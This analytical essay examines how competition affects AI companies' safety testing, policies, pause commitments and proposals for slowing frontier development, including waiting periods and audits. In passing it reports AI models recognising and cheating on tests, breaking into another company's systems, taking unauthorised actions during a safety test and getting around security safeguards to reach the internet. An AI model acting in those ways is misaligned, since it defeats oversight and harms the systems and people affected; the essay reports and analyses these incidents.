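Fernández Domingos and Han never compared people in a race with people working alone, so their experiment cannot show that competition itself made players reckless. A new experiment could give some participants the same choices, payoffs and risks but a fixed target to beat instead of a rival. It could also give randomly chosen players a head start, which would separate the effect of being behind from the habits that cause players to fall behind. Researchers would need to preregister both comparisons and randomly assign people to risk levels within the same sessions.

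The sample would also have to be larger. Based on the spread of results in the 2026 experiment, a study would need about 360 people per group to detect a difference of five percentage points, and more if partners influence each other. Other groups could face a setback that wiped out both players' earnings, or see their rival's choices only after a delay. Teams of managers or engineers from AI companies would be better participants than individuals recruited online, although few researchers could recruit hundreds of them.

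An experiment could test whether the fear of falling behind leads people to take risks by giving randomly chosen players a disadvantage and having other people work alone toward an equally distant target. If the disadvantaged players chose Unsafe more often than players who started level, and the people working alone did not, that explanation would have much stronger support. If the disadvantaged players and the people working alone took the same extra risks, the cause would more likely be the prospect of missing the prize than the presence of a rival.

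## What competition has done to companies' safety work and promises

AI companies rarely explain their safety decisions in full, so it is easier to show that a company cut corners than that competition was the reason. The best evidence would come from the people who made the decisions. Several of them have publicly blamed competition, but mostly for decisions to weaken written promises. Where a company shortened its tests or broke its own rules to release a model, the evidence that competition was the reason is mainly the timing and what insiders have told reporters.

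### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving safety testers only days with its most powerful new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeated the report and linked the change to rivalry with Google, Meta and xAI. The word "reckless" came from someone testing the models at the time. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to TechBriefly (2025).

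Testers of later models could reuse methods they had worked out for GPT-4, which may explain part of the cut. But that would not explain another complaint in TechBriefly's article, that some tests were run on a less advanced version of a model than the one released to the public.

In July 2026 some outside testers described similar time pressure, with days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) connected this to American companies' race to market, but also gave other reasons testing had become harder. Bigger tests need more computing power, companies limit how many queries a tester can run, and models increasingly recognise tests and cheat on them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to the voluntary nature of the arrangement, which means testers have to keep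 good relations with the companies. Competition may make companies want shorter tests, and testers accept them because they depend on the companies for access.

Staff complaints blame competition more directly. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), staff also accused managers of putting winning the race ahead of safety. People who talk to reporters may be unusually worried, but they are more likely than outsiders to know what their managers discuss.

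### Rules that gave way at release

Some companies have broken or reinterpreted their own safety rules. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has investigated.

xAI's case is the clearest. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it published a full safety policy that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also treated the release as a violation.

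The other two cases date from February 2026. Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, and it scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google had promised new safety evaluations for any material increase in performance, but when the Midas Project asked about them, Google pointed to its evaluations of the older model. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety report, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

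OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability but released it without safeguards that, according to the Midas Project, the company's own rules required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the rules were ambiguously worded and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said it believed this model could not. Gallagher points out that OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to test for that ability.

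Competition could explain all three cases, and Gallagher thinks market pressure makes such failures predictable. Her evidence is much stronger on what the companies did than on why they did it. xAI may simply have given safety little attention, since reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no sign that it had a meaningful safety team. Google later said it had run additional evaluations on Deep Think, so it may have failed only to publish them. None of these accounts includes an internal document or a witness linking a release date to a particular rival's plans.

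### Delays that cost something

Companies have also held models back when they could have sold them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the safety index, it found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in nearly every major operating system and browser. Amodei later cited the model as evidence of "very real risks to cybersecurity". Anthropic did not release a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, until June. But the company also had selfish reasons for caution. An attack using its model could have brought lawsuits and regulation, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its abilities.

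The US government imposed some restrictions on AI models, and those restrictions are weak evidence of how companies behave under competition. Within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic restored it worldwide on 1 July and that the government also decided to restrict access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

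Accidents prompted several delays in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after limited use revealed failures that its tests had missed. In August it paused some training for two weeks because several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic then announced that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

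Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock market listings. They seemed to be competing to look careful without slowing so much that they lost customers. More than 1,100 employees of four AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development. Fear of another accident, concern for investors and pressure from staff could each have led to a pause of a few weeks. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that both companies had slowed some work, "but neither is stopping".

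In September OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model because of safety concerns, the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic probably took the largest competitive risk in November, when it postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was still not good enough. Staff who moved to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading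 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company had also postponed the full internal use of one. That postponement is stronger evidence of restraint than a late release, because a company that keeps a finished model from customers loses revenue but can still use the model to speed up its own research. But better security also protects valuable models from theft, so part of the delay may have been good business. Anthropic also adopted a waiting period before using new models in research, but it was much shorter than the one Amodei had recommended. The Straits Times saw this as a sign of pressure from investors and from the race.

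### How outside reviewers grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute published the index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Scores can range from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
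| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four grades fell and one rose. The companies with the strongest models did best, and some of those furthest behind did worst. The 2013 race model predicts this pattern when each team knows its own strength, because weak teams have the least to lose by cutting safety. But one would also expect it without a race, since smaller companies have less money for safety teams and their models may be less dangerous.

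The grades have other weaknesses as a measure of corner-cutting. The reviewers relied mainly on public information and a company survey, so a secretive company can look worse than it is. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement on superintelligence. The evidence predates the summer's training pauses.

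### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

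OpenAI's Charter, which promises help to a safety-conscious rival, was still on the company's website in June 2026, but the principles OpenAI published that April leave the promise out (Euronews, 2026), so its status is unclear. The promise was never easy to enforce, because OpenAI could decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help. It may also have lapsed, because no rival can reach AGI first if OpenAI's president was right that it arrived with GPT-6 Astra. But the Charter defines AGI more strictly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

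Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism. OpenAI has kept the framework, and on 28 May 2026 it called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

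The conditions make it harder to use the clause as an excuse. But once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little risk, so a company can honestly conclude that relaxing its own rules will do little harm. If several companies each conclude this, the total risk can still grow a lot. And if a company only has to be more careful than its least careful rival, the standard may be low.

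Google DeepMind seems to have moved in the same direction. One reviewer for the safety index concluded that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Reviewers found similar retreats at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and warned that rules encourage a race to the bottom if companies may relax them whenever competitors relax theirs.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

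Anthropic had made the strongest promise. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. If a model reached a level before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its rivals did.

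Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive, whom Gallagher identifies as chief scientist Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. This is the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety promise, because the people responsible gave competition as a reason.

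They had other reasons too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a very expensive pause. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. But if a strict promise tempts a company to misread its own tests, a looser one could produce more honest reports. Competition adds to this pressure, since a pause is so expensive largely because rivals continue.

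Legal risk is a weaker explanation. A California law, SB 53, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, which gives them a reason to promise less. But Anthropic had already written a separate, thinner document to comply with that law, according to Gallagher, so its voluntary policy could have stayed strict.

Anthropic's current promises depend on what competitors do. They are in an appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

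| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety overall, and to delay until it does |
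| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row, which follows from what the appendix leaves out, describes the situation in which a race is most dangerous. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but could not automate AI research would not trigger a promised delay, although Anthropic has separate plans for safeguards against such weapons.

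Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this situation has "not yet arisen" and says it would strongly consider a pause in cases the appendix does not cover. The pretraining delay suggests that it meant this, since Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. Anthropic weakened its promise and then showed more restraint than before. Outsiders can rely on that restraint much less than on the earlier promise, because it depends on what the company's leaders decide each time.

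### When a conditional promise helps

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a conditional commitment. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a broader statement in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. The average results are then

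slowing down: 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

A company does better by slowing down when 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3, where p is the chance that its rival slows down. A company that gives its rival a 50 percent chance of slowing down expects 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If a promise from the rival raises that chance to 80 percent, the company expects 3.2 from slowing and 2.8 from racing. The promise is believable because the rival has no reason to break it. If one company slows down, the other gets 4 by slowing down too and only 3 by racing.

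Now suppose racing alone pays 5. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever the value of p. Even a company certain that its rival would slow down would gain 1 by racing. A promise alone would not help, because each company would gain by breaking its own. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other company holds back would restore the first game. A rival that could quickly detect the breach and retaliate might have the same effect.

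A promise to pause can work if companies would pause once they trusted their rivals to do the same, but not if each would gain by continuing while the others paused. Public statements do not reveal which situation AI companies are in. Leaders who say they would pause if everyone else did may mean it, but a company that intended to continue would also gain by saying so, since a rival that believed it might slow down. Felstead observes that no company paused after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, and explains that none could be confident the others would follow. The same result would have occurred if each company stood to gain by continuing while the others paused.

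Trust is harder when there are more competitors. Suppose a company has four rivals and gets a payoff of 0 for slowing down if even one of them races. If each rival is 90 percent likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66 percent, just below the two-thirds required in the first game. Anthropic's second promise has this weakness because it applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards.

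### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for slower development, Amodei (2026) described the company's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". In November, he explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) how this "Race to the Top" should work. A company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, attracts talented people through responsible practices and gives the public detailed analyses of risk. He insisted that the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

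Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates do this, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

There is some evidence that other companies followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and by 2026 five of the nine companies in the safety index had safety frameworks. But at a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American companies had also promised to maintain such frameworks, and laws have since begun to require them, so Anthropic's example is only part of the explanation. Companies could also follow Anthropic in weakening their policies. One reviewer for the index thought that Anthropic's retreat from its pause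 promise had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". That retreat cannot have caused all the weakening, because OpenAI introduced its clause about rivals ten months earlier.

A more basic objection is that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, which makes everyone else move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic leads others toward better safety but also into a race to superintelligence. If even the best company's safety is far from adequate, as he believes, the safety gains don't make up for the faster race.

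Amodei acknowledged "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. He said Anthropic had tried to manage this tension for six years, had often given up revenue or much of its lead, and had a record that supported the strategy overall. He added that the strategy also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argued that this concession means Anthropic could pursue much of the benefit from second place.

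Amodei answers the charge that Anthropic always puts winning first. His reply is less convincing on whether Anthropic has sped up its rivals, because a company can make real sacrifices and still do that. To defend the strategy fully, he would have to compare the actual industry with one without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. In Gan's illustrative model, a third racing lab adds so much risk that it would have to make the other two much safer to offset it.

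The pretraining delay is a more practical test of Amodei's theory. The theory will look stronger if rivals postpone their own training runs and those that refuse lose recruits or customers. If rivals use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic will have given up some of its lead without slowing anyone else.

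## Slowing the frontier together

Since 2023, researchers, AI company employees and eventually company heads have proposed slowing several developers at once, so that none has to give up its lead alone. The proposals have become more detailed but milder. The first would have stopped the most advanced training for at least six months. The legal rule that Amodei suggested in November 2026 would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

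### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, who included Musk, Bengio and Russell, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly.

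No lab paused, and Musk founded a new competitor, xAI, the same year. Felstead is probably right that labs kept going because none could trust the others to follow, but the choice of threshold also worked against a pause. A lab whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training until it caught up, so the pause would have mainly held back OpenAI.

Amodei has since given another reason for rejecting the idea, that companies would have had little use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared research on their alignment (whether they reliably did what their developers intended) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

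He has a point about technical research, but a pause could also have given governments time to work out how to inspect AI companies and enforce a limit. Governments could have started that work regardless of what models could do at the time. Three years later, AI company employees were still asking for tools for inspection and enforcement.

### From a pause to the option of one

On 4 June 2026, two Anthropic executives, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they proposed a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models. They wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" so that alignment research and society could keep up, but they did not call for an immediate stop.

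A pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Scientific American reported that Favaro and Clark gave few details but pointed to the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause its own development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down". He believed Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic has since postponed a training run without waiting for anyone else, which is evidence against Giansiracusa's view, although Amodei still rejects a pause.

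*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint request from employees of several companies, was published on 28 July. It says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control them. It also says that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier.

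They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The request doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, which probably made it easier to sign. It had 1,171 signatories a day after publication. By early August it had more than 1,300, from every American frontier company, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*.

Some of the signatories help decide how fast their companies move. They include Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Kaplan had defended the end of Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support through their official accounts. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate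 before the government got involved.

### Amodei's first essay

On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down now, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, in an incident at OpenAI that summer, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little harm, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar flaws could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

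The evidence for his first reason has since strengthened. The Straits Times reported that METR, whose staff have employee-like access to Anthropic, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to the doubling at which Anthropic's conditional promises begin to apply.

The forecast about damage is harder to assess. Company leaders have tended to expect developments somewhat too early, but an error of a few months would do little to weaken the case for preparing.

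Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
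- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes a later limit on speed easier to check, but does not slow anything by itself. The 2023 letter lacked such a step. The second step contains the common rule, which Anthropic could not introduce alone.

Amodei was also more optimistic than in 2023 about what companies could do with extra time. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He wrote that if slowing down delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

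Researchers can plausibly learn more from models that misbehave in realistic ways than they could from GPT-4, but whether they could learn enough in a year or two is much less certain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The project thinks a year or two would not be enough to learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI sped up the research.

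*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Amodei's call within hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. The support from the three rival developers was not very surprising, since earlier statements by Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI had suggested similar views.

Their agreement makes a common rule more likely, because a government that proposed one could expect less resistance. It is weaker evidence that any of them would slow down first, since a company that meant to keep racing could say the same.

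OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay therefore looks more like a response to a specific failure than a first step towards pacing development.

### The White House accord

Two days after the essay, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Yet on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia took part even though Huang had just opposed Amodei's plan.

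The companies agreed to four layers of protection for frontier models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* describes them as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by each company's board. The layers are meant to back each other up. If a control fails, the company's monitors may notice. If they don't, or if managers ignore them, outside auditors may find the problem and directors can demand a response.

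None of the four layers limits speed, so a company that passed its audits could develop AI as fast as it liked. The accord resembles Asilomar's Race Avoidance principle more than the 2023 letter, because it targets corner-cutting rather than the race itself. Gan's model implies that this approach would not slow competing labs, though better safety work could still reduce the danger.

Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. A company that broke it would therefore face no legal penalty under the accord itself. The phrase "morally binding" suggests that embarrassment, rather than fines, is supposed to deter breaches. This can happen only if outsiders learn about a breach, and an auditor who reports privately to the board does not inform them.

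Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since independent auditors go beyond self-policing. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord could also lead to something stronger, because the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

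### From a voluntary plan to a law

Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November. In it he outlined a law with five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
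2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
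5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once a model reached certain capability thresholds, the company could not continue training or deploying it without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first and third elements mainly let outsiders see what a company is doing. The second could stop a dangerous project but would not slow a company that kept passing its tests. The last two would limit the speed of development even if nothing had gone wrong.

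The fourth element addresses recursive self-improvement. Amodei pointed out that AI companies have used AI for years to write data-filtering code and make chips work more efficiently, and he did not want to ban that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thought this might soon be possible and that no company should do it.

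He would separate the two with a waiting period. Companies could still use AI for research, but not their newest model. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could increase substantially.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those two weeks, it will not use a model that advances the frontier to research ways of making future models more capable, though it can still use the model for safety and security work. Parekh reports that the company is also moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capability researchers, to safety, alignment and security. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve.

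Amodei recommends a legal wait of 60 days but is prepared to impose only 14 on his own company, which is roughly what the race models would predict. He can sincerely recommend the longer wait because a legal requirement would hold back every American frontier developer.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own essay on keeping humans in control. They proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Both companies supported common limits but emphasised different ones. Amodei's waiting period restricts how quickly a company can move from one model to the next, while OpenAI's proposal restricts how capable the models can become.

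### How much the measures would slow AI

A short calculation shows how a waiting period works. Suppose research speed is proportional to the capability of the model doing the research, so that capability doubles every D months. Now suppose researchers can use only models that are at least W months old. If the new doubling time is D′, their model is weaker than the newest one by a factor of 2^(W/D′), and research slows by the same factor:

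D′ = D × 2^(W/D′)

If capability would otherwise double every six months, a two-month wait lengthens the doubling time to about 7.3 months, and a 14-day wait lengthens it to about 6.3 months. With the two-month wait, three doublings would take almost 22 months instead of 18. The total delay is longer than the wait because each generation of models starts later and has weaker help in its development.

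If capability would otherwise double every month, a two-month wait would lengthen the doubling time to two months, halving the speed of progress. The faster AI improves itself, the more the wait slows it. Amodei aptly compared the measure to a control rod, which limits the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In practice the effect would probably be smaller, because research also depends on chips and on experiments that take time no matter which model runs them.

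Two groups have made more detailed estimates. Lifland gives median delays to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
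|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain. Both sets of estimates depend on a forecast in which AI takes over AI research within the next few years.

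Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count as significant. To prevent this, the agency enforcing the rule would have to measure the total improvement since the last model that completed the wait.

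The exception for safety work, which Anthropic has made in its own version, creates another difficulty because a model that finds a better way to monitor training may also find a way to make training more efficient. Evaluators inside the company could look at what researchers asked the model to do, but could not easily stop people from remembering a useful result.

Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run would slow AI progress by much less than six weeks. According to Lifland, postponing pretraining by that long delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. Research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the later run with better methods. The delay can still be commercially costly, because customers get the new model later. Amodei seems to have meant this cost when he called the delay "very substantial".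 The main safety benefit comes from the work staff did during the six weeks, such as fixing security flaws.

None of these delays comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about a third of a year. At that rate, a full year's delay would require a wait of almost six months. It would probably require more, because longer waits add less delay per day of waiting: 2.6 days for the 14-day wait, but 2.1 for the 60-day wait.

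Amodei could reply that he called for the wait to grow longer over time, and that his law has a fifth element, thresholds that would block a model until safety caught up. These could delay a model for any length of time, but their effect would depend entirely on where regulators set them and what evidence of safety they accepted. Lifland considers such thresholds less promising than capping the compute that companies use for AI research.

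### Whether slowing down is enough

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, he wrote, the company would stop.

Lifland would reverse the order. The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Development would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

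The disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes careful engineering can make the risks "very small". If he is right, moderate delays may give companies enough time to do that engineering. Mowshowitz thinks nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, so a company can follow every procedure correctly and still fail. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the same will hold for much more powerful ones.

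That criticism seems fair. Amodei's comparison of today's models to a gold mine explains why research is now productive, but it does not show how much is left to discover. Still, Lifland and Mowshowitz both support much of the proposed law. Lifland backs the first three elements and is enthusiastic about waiting periods, though he wants them longer. He thinks even the 14-day version has some value, because it lets a company practise the technique before more depends on it.

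### Who should set the pace

Some critics object less to the speed of development than to company leaders choosing it. Those leaders have a financial interest in the decision, and the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in it. A company can also easily withdraw a voluntary limit. Anthropic calls its new measures experiments, and it has already replaced one promise to pause with a weaker one.

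Amodei largely concedes this. He wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and his proposed law would let a government agency lengthen the wait and block models. Until such a law exists, a company that refused to set its own pace would move at its competitors' pace. The objection is therefore a good reason to replace voluntary limits with law, but a poor reason to go without them in the meantime.

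Government control has problems too, because the science of assessing AI risk is still immature and officials would often have to make disputed judgements about whether a model was safe enough. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements, but he would still rather have governments make them than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

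People also disagree over whether the federal government or the states should decide. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state rules on frontier AI only within very narrow limits. A federal law is more likely than it was in September because the Democrats are about to take control of Congress, although Trump could veto it.

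Other critics suspect that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post about the June proposal, calls it convenient that Anthropic would keep earning revenue while its competitors paused. The post also recalls that some of the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent early on the day it announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not see it as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The company had another possible motive for the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that it was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

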